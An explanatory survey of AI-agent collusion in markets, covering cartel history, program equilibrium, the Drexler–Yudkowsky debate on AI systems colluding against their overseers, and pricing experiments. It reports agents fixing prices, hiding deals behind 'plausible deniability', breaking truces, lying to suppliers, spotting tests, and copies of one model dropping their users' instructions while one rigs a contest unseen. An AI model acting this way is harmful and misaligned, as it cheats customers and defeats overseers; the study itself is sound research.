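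In his research survey, *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, Ghaemi expects language models to make a cartel easier to establish, monitor and enforce because they have already learned how people negotiate. Agents that learn by trial and error would have to develop a shared code before one could propose anything to another. A language model agent with a memory could also look back on a failed price war and write itself a rule never to price below a certain floor. But Ghaemi expects that in some markets agents could not collude without communicating. His survey describes stable coordination between two agents, occasional breakdowns with three or four, and growing difficulty with five or more, which is less coordination than Ezrachi and Stucke expect.

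Language probably helps with some of these tasks more than others. It makes proposing terms almost effortless. Monitoring depends on whether the reports are true, and the lysine producers, who could talk as much as they liked, never agreed on an auditor. Threats are also easy to make, but Sewon ignored several. Ghaemi also overgeneralises when he describes language-model agents as patient because their design maximises discounted future rewards. This applies only to agents trained with such rewards, not to prompted agents.

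A more radical view is that very capable agents could do without most of the organisation. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* argues that agents become more alike as their reasoning improves, because they make fewer of the errors that set them apart and come closer to the best action for a given situation and goal. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's.) An agent could then predict what an equally capable rival would do by working out what it would do itself in the rival's place. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about superintelligent AI, similarly expects such agents to model one another's likely reasoning and cooperate with those they expect to cooperate in return.

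### Programs that read each other's code

The simplest form of this idea is program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's code before it acts.

In Harrington's two-price market, a firm earns 6 by undercutting a rival that prices high. If the firms meet only once and use ordinary pricing, both choose the low price. Firm A could instead submit a program that charges the high price if the rival's code is identical to its own, and the low price otherwise. Firm B could then copy that program or submit something else.

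| Firm B's program | Price A charges | Price B charges | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same code as A's | High | High | 4 | 4 |
| Always charge the low price | Low | Low | 2 | 2 |
| Always charge the high price | Low | High | 6 | 1 |

B earns the most by copying A's program. It can no longer get the 6 from undercutting, because any program written to undercut A has different code, and A's program responds to the difference before either firm sells anything. A faces the same choice, so neither firm gains by switching to another program.

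The two firms get the monopoly price without a second meeting, and the discount factor does not matter. Reading the code replaces checking past sales. Punishment also becomes more credible, because the program contains no instruction to forgive cheating.

The result requires two strong assumptions about the code that the rival reads: it must be the code that sets the price, and its owner must be unable to change it afterwards. A firm that could display the matching program and run another would do so and earn 6. The programs must also match exactly, so a single extra space would prevent cooperation. Researchers have since relaxed that condition by letting a program cooperate when it can prove that the other will, but both programs must still be open to inspection.

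Choosing the terms also remains a problem. The firms could both submit a program under which A undercuts B a quarter of the time and B always prices high. A would then earn 4.5 on average and B 3.25, which B would still prefer to the 2 it gets if the programs fail to match. There are many such programs, and the firms would have to settle on one before submitting it. ADM and Ajinomoto spent more than a year on a similar problem.

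Bruno Salcedo applied related assumptions to pricing in 2015 and concluded that collusion between algorithms was inevitable. Calvano and colleagues object that his result depends on two assumptions: that algorithms can read one another's intentions, and that firms are to some extent committed not to revise their algorithms.

Today's language-model agents do not meet these conditions. A firm does not normally show competitors its agent's instructions, and it can change them at any time. The model's behaviour also comes from billions of numbers, which nobody can read the way they can read the two-line program above. The closest thing to matching code is probably two firms renting the same model. An agent with this information could make a reasonable guess about how its rival would respond, and could test the guess by giving another copy of the model the rival's situation. But it could not check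 what instructions the rival firm had given its agent.

### Drexler and Yudkowsky on whether diversity prevents collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks that collusion is avoidable even between superintelligent systems. In his 2022 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he explains how people could use such systems safely without trusting any one of them. His plan is to give different systems opposing jobs, so that one proposes a design and another looks for its faults, or one acts and another audits. The more the systems differ in knowledge and purpose, the harder it is for all of them to collude secretly. Drexler looks for conditions that would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested system, and concludes that among systems that only answer questions, it "can readily be avoided".

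The people in charge could limit messages between the systems and deny them a shared clock, so that the systems could not time their actions together. They could also return a system to an earlier state and ask it the same question in many different ways, which would make it risky for the system to try to keep a lie consistent. Antitrust authorities use a cruder version of this when they reduce the fine for a cartel member that confesses.

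Others have proposed diversity across a whole society of AI systems. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) responds to the book *Gaming the Future*, which predicts that a variety of AI systems will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution.

Yudkowsky replied to Drexler that if twenty systems are much smarter than the people controlling them, and all would gain from cooperating, those people should not expect to make them betray one another. The systems might find a strategy nobody had foreseen. He does not think different aims would prevent cooperation, because two systems can gain from it unless their aims are almost exactly opposed. For example, two systems that each aim to control everything would still do better with an even chance of control than with the certainty that people will switch both off.

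Drexler answered that he claimed only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that fail do not refute him. In his view, anyone who dismisses the whole approach needs something like a theorem. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof either way. He accepted that somewhat weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but doubted they would be powerful enough to protect anyone from later, stronger systems. Drexler thought they would be, because a system can excel at a limited task such as engineering design.

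Another participant in the discussion pointed out that copies of the same model are a difficult case for Drexler, because a copy may see no reason to betray another copy of itself. Drexler accepted that copies might support one another's deceptions, and proposed that for some purposes people should treat their answers as coming from a single source.

Yudkowsky's point about different aims applies to cartels however intelligent their members are. ADM and Ajinomoto wanted the same customers, but both wanted a higher price. AI agents that sell for rival firms share that interest in a higher price, so their rivalry is not the opposition that Drexler's plan requires. An agent that works for a customer or a regulator would come closer to that kind of opposition.

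Drexler's safeguards also need somebody to put them in place, and in a market no one assigns the agents opposing jobs. Each firm chooses its own agent, several may choose the same model, and the agents interact thousands of times with a record of what happened before. His argument therefore offers little reassurance about markets as they are, though it suggests how a regulator might make them safer. Yudkowsky's argument is about systems far more capable than the agents firms are likely to use for pricing by the end of 2028.

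### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to what agents can do at each stage of a cartel's work, and experiments can test most of them separately.

- **Agreeing on terms:** Can three or more agents settle on a high price without exchanging messages? If they can talk, can they also agree on who sells how much?
- **Checking compliance:** Can agents tell a secret discount from a fall in demand when they cannot see every price, and can they recognise a false sales report?
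- **Compensating members:** Will an agent that sells less than its share keep its price up if nobody pays it, and will the others pay if they have the means?
- **Punishing cheats:** When one agent cuts its price, do the others respond strongly enough to make the cut unprofitable, even at a cost to themselves?
- **Holding the group together:** Does collusion survive when one firm changes its model or its instructions, or when a new seller arrives with a different kind of agent?
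- **Staying hidden:** Can agents that talk conceal an arrangement from the people who deploy them, and do agents that collude silently leave any evidence to conceal?

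## Reaching an agreement by talking

Cartel members kept talking long after they had agreed on a price. Levenstein and Suslow studied why in a sample of 41 international cartels, 23 of which had five members or fewer. Top executives usually made the first agreement and then met two or three times a year to renegotiate it. Their subordinates met more often, in many cases about twice as often, to carry it out. In the copper tubes cartel, the executives were known as the elephants and their subordinates as the sweepers.

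### What cartel members used talk for

Levenstein and Suslow distinguish four uses of communication. The most obvious is to settle on one arrangement when several would be sustainable. Firms that all preferred the same arrangement might reach it without talking, but firms usually rank the options differently. People in laboratory experiments can coordinate silently on an option that stands out, though they do worse if it looks unfair or inefficient. Most of this communication is what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can verify.

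Firms also use costly signals to win better terms, as ADM did with its factory tours. In 1908 a representative of the German bromine cartel travelled to St Louis and told the Dow Chemical Company to accept the cartel's terms at once, or the Germans would sell bromine in the United States at half the market price. This threat was only cheap talk, because a costly signal would have required an actual price war.

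The third use, monitoring, is a separate cartel function. The fourth use is building trust. In the European cement cartel, the chairman of the export committee complained about poor attendance and told members that their greatest advantage was probably the close personal contacts they made at meetings. Members who trust one another can spend less on monitoring. Levenstein and Suslow claim that frequent communication clearly helped these cartels, but not that the cartels would have failed without it.

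How much a cartel has to negotiate depends on what it sells. In the 1950s General Electric, Westinghouse and other American makers of electrical equipment rigged bids for small components by taking turns according to the phases of the moon. Once they had the rule, they hardly needed to speak. The rule did not work for turbine generators, which were custom-made and so expensive that one order could provide a year's sales. The firms had to discuss every order.

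The European cartel in electrical and mechanical carbon products had a harder problem, because its products came in too many materials, shapes and sizes for a short list of prices to cover. According to Harrington's survey, the members developed a detailed method of calculating prices, meant to ensure that they would all quote the same price for a given product. Firms that sell different mixes of products will disagree about almost every term in such a formula.

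Even a detailed agreement leaves out events its members did not foresee. Levenstein and Suslow cite a 2001 study by the economists David Genesove and Wallace Mullin, who used notes of the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute, a trade association that American sugar refiners founded in the late 1920s. The refiners agreed there on common business practices rather than on prices or quotas. For example, they agreed to announce prices openly and give no secret discounts, which made any price cut easier to see. They kept meeting to interpret the rules and adapt them to new cases. A refiner could also use the meetings to explain a move that the others might have taken for cheating.

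A cartel agreement can therefore be anything from a single number to a code that members reinterpret every week. Nearly all the experiments with AI agents involve simple agreements.

### Price floors in games and auctions

AI agents can agree on prices quickly. In a pricing game that Anthropic described in August 2026, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them 10 wholesale, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. The experimenters gave them a private channel. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate "who covers which niches". By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

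In another version the experimenters removed every direct channel, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. But sellers with identical costs can also arrive at identical prices by competing, so the evidence for collusion depends on how far the prices were above cost, which Anthropic does not report. It also doesn't name the model or give the number of runs, so although the game shows that agents can reach an agreement within three rounds, we can't tell how often they do.

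The agents may have agreed more easily because they were similar. In a separate Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents running on the same model gave a branch of their shared code the same name, "mvp-game-loop", without planning to. Agents this similar will presumably also find the same price floor reasonable. Agents from rival firms that use different models may take longer to agree.

Mazur's *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* covers more models. In each game, three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded in a sealed auction for eight rounds. Each seller submitted an ask, the lowest price it would accept, and each buyer submitted a bid. Matched pairs traded at the midpoint between the ask and the bid, so a seller who raised its ask by 10 gained 5 if it still found a buyer. The agents could send messages over a channel that the prompt compared to WhatsApp.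 Their goal was to maximise profit over the session, and the prompt did not suggest any use for the messages.

Sellers proposed minimum asks to each other, and sometimes proposed taking turns. GPT-4o suggested that it ask 70 and another seller ask 71, so that GPT-4o would win that round, and that the other seller win the next. Grok 4 proposed a rotation and told one seller to sit out when a sale would be unprofitable. These are simple versions of the phases-of-the-moon rule, and they show agents proposing how to divide sales as well as what to charge.

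To measure how common such conduct was, Mazur had OpenAI's o3 model read the game logs and score each agent's conduct for illegality on a scale up to 10. Of the 13 models, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 most often scored 7 or more, in 75% and 71% of their games. GPT-4o and Grok 3 Beta did so least often, in 23% and 19%.

These percentages probably overstate how often sellers formed cartels. The judge scored conduct and did not measure whether prices rose above what they would have been without the chat. It was also one of the 13 competitors. More seriously, it gave high scores to deals between a seller and a buyer. In games where sellers could not message one another, DeepSeek R1 told a buyer to bid 50 while it asked 14, so that they would trade at 32 and "undercut others". The judge gave this 10 out of 10. The pair may have been abusing the auction's matching rules, but a seller who wins a customer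 with a private low price is competing with the other sellers.

Unlike Mazur's scores, *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compares auctions with and without a communication channel between sellers. Sellers who could message one another colluded more. Their tendency to collude also varied between models, and changed when the experimenters added oversight or messages from an authority figure pressing the agents for results.

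### Price agreements in Vending-Bench Arena

The richest record of AI agents making agreements comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses. Its *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The model finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email, sets prices and deals with complaints, exchanging 3,000 to 6,000 messages over the year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They may email each other, trade and collaborate, but each is scored only on its own balance.

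Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices. Three months later, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models. Three later sets of games had very different results.

| Results published | Models competing | Games | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Only Fable 5 proposed any; Opus 4.8 accepted; GPT-5.5 never did |
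| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in every game; Sol proposed a price floor |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None |

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose a cartel. Volume explains only part of the difference in emails about coordination, because Fable 5 sent them at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate even after adjusting for the total number of emails.

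Andon Labs also reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. These simulations are separate from the Arena, so their results should not be added to the five games in the table. The sample is also small enough that, if the two models were equally prone to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in ten.

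Fable 5's notes show that it recognised what it was doing. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run it considered offering a price agreement to a rival called Owen, reasoning that the deal could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". In July, Opus 5 also recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act but later proposed price floors and a division of products, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

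Published accounts follow one of the July agreements from proposal to collapse. Reece (2026) quotes part of TechCrunch's account, and Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, retells more of it in Ukrainian. The agents used human names, and each knew that its competitors were AI models but not which model was using which name. GPT-5.6 Sol noticed that everyone was buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle and proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. It promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days.

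The others accepted, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report the matter to management, because Sol's move was competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus 5 then matched the $2.14, Sol complained to management and demanded a fine or disqualification. The simulated management sent the same noncommittal reply to every report and never intervened.

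Opus 5 broke more truces than Sol. Across all the runs, TechRepublic counts 11 truces broken by Opus 5, two by GPT and one by Kimi K3. These counts are not failure rates, since a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Still, 14 broken agreements in six games is a poor record for three sellers that could write to one another at any time. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 once dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi.

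Without being instructed to, Opus 5 also went into wholesaling and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. This kind of agreement is harder to abandon than a price floor, which rests only on promises, because Opus 5 could withdraw the discount the next time a competitor ordered stock. Fable 5 had planned something similar in June, when it wanted to turn a competitor into a dependent customer.

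No cartels formed in the September games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. A general improvement in honesty does not explain the absence of cartels, because the models still acted dishonestly in other ways. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 lied to its rivals and suppliers.

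The drop from six out of six games for Opus 5 to none out of four for Opus 5.5 is too large to be chance. But the competitors had also changed, and may have been less willing partners. The September models made money without cartels, with average final balances of $10,530 for GPT-6 Sol, $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

Some models also recognise the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the paper describing the benchmark in the version without competitors. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. Such awareness could make collusion more or less likely. Fable 5 had reasoned in June that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway", and an agent that thinks nobody will be hurt may collude more freely. But an agent that suspects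 it is being graded may refuse deals that it would accept in a real shop.

### Whether a profit target is an instruction to collude

One could object that these agents were only doing what their prompts asked. Andon Labs' prompt makes profit the primary goal and tells the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". The Arena prompt for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, went further. *Andon Labs*, an online note about the company's role in Anthropic's safety testing, quotes it as telling the agents that they were competing and that underperformers faced shutdown. Mazur's prompt described each agent as "solely" an execution algorithm and left risk checks to another system, which could be read as telling the agent that it was not responsible for obeying the law. If agents are judged only on money and nobody enforces the law, collusion may be the correct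 way to do the task.

The models' behaviour is the best evidence that a profit target is not an instruction to fix prices. If it were, GPT-5.5 disobeyed it, because it had the same goal as Fable 5 in the same games and never accepted an invitation to collude. Opus 5.5 also disobeyed it some thirty times. The models that did collude did not treat the goal as an order to do so either. Fable 5 described its plan as "technically collusion, which is risky", and weighed that risk against the payoff, which would make little sense if it believed its employer had ordered a cartel.

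Each agent also had its own target, and nobody asked the agents to maximise their joint profit. Sol had a reason to propose the $2.15 floor, but it had an equally good reason to undercut that floor by charging $2.14. If it had been instructed to run a cartel, it would have had to propose the floor and keep to it.

The agreements in these experiments count as unaided because no human suggested them or carried the messages. A profit target does not count as human help in fixing prices. Companies set such targets for their sales managers every year, and a manager who responds by fixing prices cannot usually claim that the target required it.

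The objection points to a real gap in the evidence. A careful firm would tell its agent to obey competition law, and would probably give it someone to ask. Agrawal and colleagues found that oversight and pressure from authority affect collusion, so the wording of a prompt and its setting are likely to matter. Mazur lists a firm ban on coordinating prices as a future experiment. Until somebody runs that test on the models that collude most readily, the results apply only to agents given little more than a profit target. A ban might not always work, since Fable 5 reasoned its way around a rule it had stated in the same run.

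### Making an agreement and keeping it

Agreeing on a price by talking is *shown unprompted*. Models from several developers have done it in three settings, usually within a few messages. The ability is clear, although the newest models in the Arena did not use it.

Dividing up sales by a simple rule gets the same grade on less evidence, mainly the rotations in Mazur's auctions. Agents have *not shown* that they can negotiate unequal quotas, which the lysine producers found much harder than agreeing on a price. The experiments have hardly tested this, because every seller in Anthropic's game had the same wholesale price, as did the sellers who discussed the $2.15 floor, so none had an obvious claim to more than an equal share. None of these experiments required agents to work out a pricing formula, as the carbon producers did, or to keep reinterpreting a set of rules, as the sugar refiners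 did.

The closest evidence about bargaining when somebody has to lose comes from an experiment that did not involve pricing. Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting orders, each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. In several runs, the copies of Claude Mythos 5 agreed to hold a performance contest, and the losers gave up their own users' instructions. The agent assigned Rust looked for a contest that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and warned itself not to be caught choosing the measure to suit its case. However, the copies only had to settle a conflict over one piece of software, while a cartel agreement must also leave each member enough profit to keep it from cheating later.

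Keeping an agreement is also *not shown*. In Mazur's auctions, Claude Sonnet 4 told the other sellers that they had pushed the trading price from 66 to 83, so some agreements evidently held for a while, but eight rounds are too few to show that they would last. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same incentives as Harrington's two-price market. The agents could talk and all settled on the same strategy, but then they all defected at once and ruined their joint result. The Arena games lasted a simulated year, which gave the agents time to rebuild broken truces, but they kept breaking them and mostly went unpunished.

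Talking may also matter less than these failures suggest. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a run in which Fable 5 was invited to join a cartel and replied that it would not agree to fix prices. But in its private reasoning, it planned to match its competitors' higher prices anyway, because that "would likely maximize profit for everyone".

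## Keeping prices high without talking

In that run, Fable 5 planned to charge cartel prices without joining a cartel. Human cartels could have tried the same thing, but they kept meeting even though they risked prison. Harrington inferred from this that they would have earned less without talking. AI agents may be better than people at this, because they react faster and two of them may be running on the same model.

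### What Q-learning agents learned

The early evidence comes from Q-learning agents and their tables of numbers. If Q(s, a) is the number for price a in situation s, and charging that price earns a profit of π and leads to situation s′, the update is:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × highest Q in s′]

Here δ is the discount factor, and α, the learning rate, determines how far one period's experience moves the estimate. In Harrington's two-price market, suppose that α is 0.1, δ is 0.9, and the agent's estimate for pricing high after both sellers priced high is 30. The agent prices high again and earns 4, and its highest estimate in the next situation is 35. The new estimate is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (4 + 0.9 × 35), or 30.55.

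The formula has no term for collusion. But if a price cut leads to a price war, the low profits gradually reduce the number the agent stores for that cut, until it stops cutting. This takes a long time because the agent updates only one number each period.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tests two such agents in a simulated market. Customers tend to buy the cheaper product, but some still buy the other, and some buy nothing if both are expensive. Each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. Most later experiments use the same market, so their prices are comparable.

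The agents typically settled somewhat below the monopoly price and well above the competitive one. Such a price can capture most of the gain from collusion. If both sellers charge 1.80, for example, the profit index is about 0.9. When the experimenters forced one agent to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. With three or four sellers, the agents colluded less, but still substantially.

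### Strategy or incomplete learning

Critics questioned whether the agents had learned a strategy or had just stopped learning too early. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain the high price, from spurious collusion, in which the agents have failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable.

Spurious collusion does occur. In a 2008 experiment that Calvano and colleagues discuss, Waltman and Kaymak tested Q-learning agents that had no memory of past actions and gave no weight to later profit. These agents could not punish rivals or be deterred by punishment, yet they restricted output even more than far-sighted agents did. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) reports high prices from even simpler software that makes no threats. Prices can rise by mistake when each seller's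 program ignores its rivals in estimating demand. If both sellers happen to cut their prices together, neither gains many customers, so each program estimates that customers are barely sensitive to price and raises its own price.

The debate over Calvano and colleagues' agents is mostly about exploration, meaning the random prices an agent tries in order to learn. Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that imperfect exploration explained the high prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a later analysis in which agents that explored enough did not collude. But that result is ambiguous, because heavy exploration may prevent genuine collusion as well as correct mistakes. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that an agent cannot learn to collude with a rival that prices at random, because such a rival never punishes a price cut. Calvano and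 colleagues maintain, in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, that agents that explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, accept that Q-learning agents can learn to collude but doubt that it matters in practice. Learning typically took hundreds of thousands of periods. Half a million periods is nearly 1,400 years at one price a day, and almost a year at one price a minute. Competitors must also start the same algorithm at the same time with the same settings, and keep using it even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried earned more. Den Boer and colleagues think firms would need a cartel agreement to synchronise this closely.

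More advanced learning algorithms weaken the objection about time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that such algorithms learned to collude much faster in the same market, though only in some runs. The objection about synchronisation is harder to answer for software that each firm trains from scratch, but it is weaker for language models, which are already trained and which many firms rent from the same few developers.

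### Language models reach high prices quickly

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; last revised August 2026) replaced the Q-learning agents with two copies of GPT-4. Each agent received both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and kept notes for itself. Neither agent was given the demand formula or told that its competitor was a machine.

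The researchers compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority. The first added an instruction not to undermine profitability, and the second added that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. In 21 runs of 300 periods with each prompt, both produced prices above the competitive level. With the first prompt, profits came close to the monopoly level, and prices sometimes exceeded what a monopolist would charge.

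Agents with the first prompt also answered, when asked, that undercutting sells more, so the prompts must have changed what the agents paid attention to. Fish and colleagues tested this by rewinding runs and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by an average of about 5% of the monopoly markup over cost, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Reasoning about avoiding price wars is therefore one cause of the high prices, but these effects are too small to explain most of the gap.

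It is less clear how well the result carries over to other models. Fish and colleagues report that it holds for GPT-5.2, but that model reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions in Tran and Yu's experiment. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra repeated the original design with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second.

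The most direct contrary evidence comes from *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, a paper by Bagaria, Wai and colleagues from the consultancy Keystone. They used essentially the first prompt but ran the market for 3,000 periods, eight times for each of two OpenAI models. Pairs of o3-mini agents reached the competitive price within 500 to 700 periods. Pairs of GPT-4o agents also moved towards it but did not always reach it by the end. The GPT-4o result is weaker evidence because the model had found the best price in only a third of its tests as a single seller.

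The o3-mini result suggests that some experiments stop too soon, since Fish and colleagues' runs would have ended before o3-mini finished cutting its prices. But 300 periods is ten months for a shop that resets its prices daily, so even temporary high prices could cost customers a lot.

### Dividing products between sellers

Agents can also avoid competition by selling different things. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) let two agents each choose how much of two products to make. Firm A's unit costs were 40 for the first product and 50 for the second, and firm B's were the reverse. Neither agent could send messages.

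Some specialisation is efficient in this market, but under competition the firm with the higher cost would still make over a third of each product's sales, according to the standard formula. In a run with GPT-4.1, each agent instead ended up as the only seller of one product. Customers' surplus, the value they got beyond what they paid, fell to 73% of its competitive level. That corresponds to a price of about 69, compared with 63 under competition.

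Once an agent had left a market, it never returned, although returning would have raised its profit until the rival reacted. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents understood the rival would retaliate. But an agent that had stopped considering the second product would behave the same way, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The difference in costs also gave the agents an obvious way to divide the market. In one run, even costs of 49 and 50 were different enough. The lysine producers all made the same product, so they had no comparably obvious way to decide how much each should sell.

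### More sellers, and different agents

Keppo and colleagues, in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how collusion changes when the agents differ. Two copies of a DeepSeek model, both told to value future profit, settled on a price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive price. That gap fell to 10% when one agent was told to care only about current profit, and to 7% when one agent could not see its rival's past prices. If both sellers charged the average price in each case, the profit indices would be roughly 0.9, 0.5 and 0.36.

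A language model paired with a Q-learning agent never settled on a stable price within 1,000 periods, and prices ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Pairing a larger DeepSeek model with a smaller one hardly changed the price, which settled at 1.78, but the models took more than twice as long to reach it.

Keppo and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini and found that differences between agents again lowered the price. Two identical patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price, which drove away many customers and left their profit index at only about 0.14. When one agent pursued only current profit, the price fell to 2.00 and the index rose to about 0.96. Differences between agents can therefore make a cartel more profitable if the agents would otherwise price too high.

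Telling both GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion brought their price down to 1.04, barely above cost. At that price, a firm would earn about a tenth of its competitive profit, so few firms would willingly use such an instruction. A warning had a weaker effect on Garra's agents, reducing their high prices but not eliminating them.

Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, even in experiments with more sellers, where the competitive price is lower. The last two columns instead use the competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from the same demand formula.

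| Identical agents | Price reached | Increase over 1.47 | Competitive price for that number | Increase over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Three agents reached a price of 2.00, exactly the monopoly price for three sellers. Four agents priced about as far above their competitive price as two did. Five never settled within 1,000 periods, and their price in the table is the lowest that any of them charged at the end, averaged over the runs. Coordination gets harder with more sellers, since four agents needed 542 periods to settle and two needed 195. But it declines much less steeply than Keppo and colleagues' percentages suggest.

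### Markets with several models

Competing firms may well use models from different developers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in the same kind of market, using small, cheap models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 periods. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

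| Four sellers | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 |
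| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

Running the same model was neither necessary nor sufficient for high profits. The GPT agents followed one another's prices without settling, usually far above the monopoly level. Prices settled in 11 of 100 runs in markets with at least two GPT sellers or one seller of each model, compared with 102 of 120 runs in markets without GPT. When all four sellers used different models, half the runs ended near the competitive price and only three near the monopoly price. The difference between this market and the single-model markets is the best supported effect of mixing models. The effects of particular pairings are less certain because none remains statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

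Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, whose work Lee describes, found that pairs of different models divided markets about as much as pairs of the same model. So if two sellers use models from different developers, that difference may do little to protect customers.

Lee's data also show how the agents found a common price without talking. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, the midpoint of the range the prompt allowed. Both prices were above the monopoly level, and the agents cut them for about 30 periods before mostly stopping. They therefore never had to get several sellers to raise prices together, which Kühn and Tadelis considered hard. An agent that takes over a real shop inherits the existing prices, which may be competitive, and Lee's experiment does not show that it could get its rivals to join it in raising them.

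The agents also did not share the gains evenly. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. By charging six cents less, each DeepSeek seller earned more profit than each Gemini seller, and the difference was about a quarter of the full gain from collusion. Gemini rarely responded to new undercutting once the market had settled, so it kept losing sales to DeepSeek. A human manager would probably notice the lost sales and change the agent's instructions.

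### Two sellers advised by one model

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) mathematically models two sellers who take pricing advice from the same language model, which its developer periodically retrains. The language model has some tendency to recommend high prices, and its output fidelity measures how closely its actual recommendations follow that tendency. Firms that want consistent, reproducible answers will increase this fidelity.

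In Harrington's two-price market, if both sellers always receive the same recommendation, a high price earns each of them 4 and a low price earns each of them 2. Retraining that rewards profitable advice will then favour high prices, even if neither seller knows that the other uses the same model. If the recommendations are independent, the low price earns more whatever the other seller does, so retraining favours low prices.

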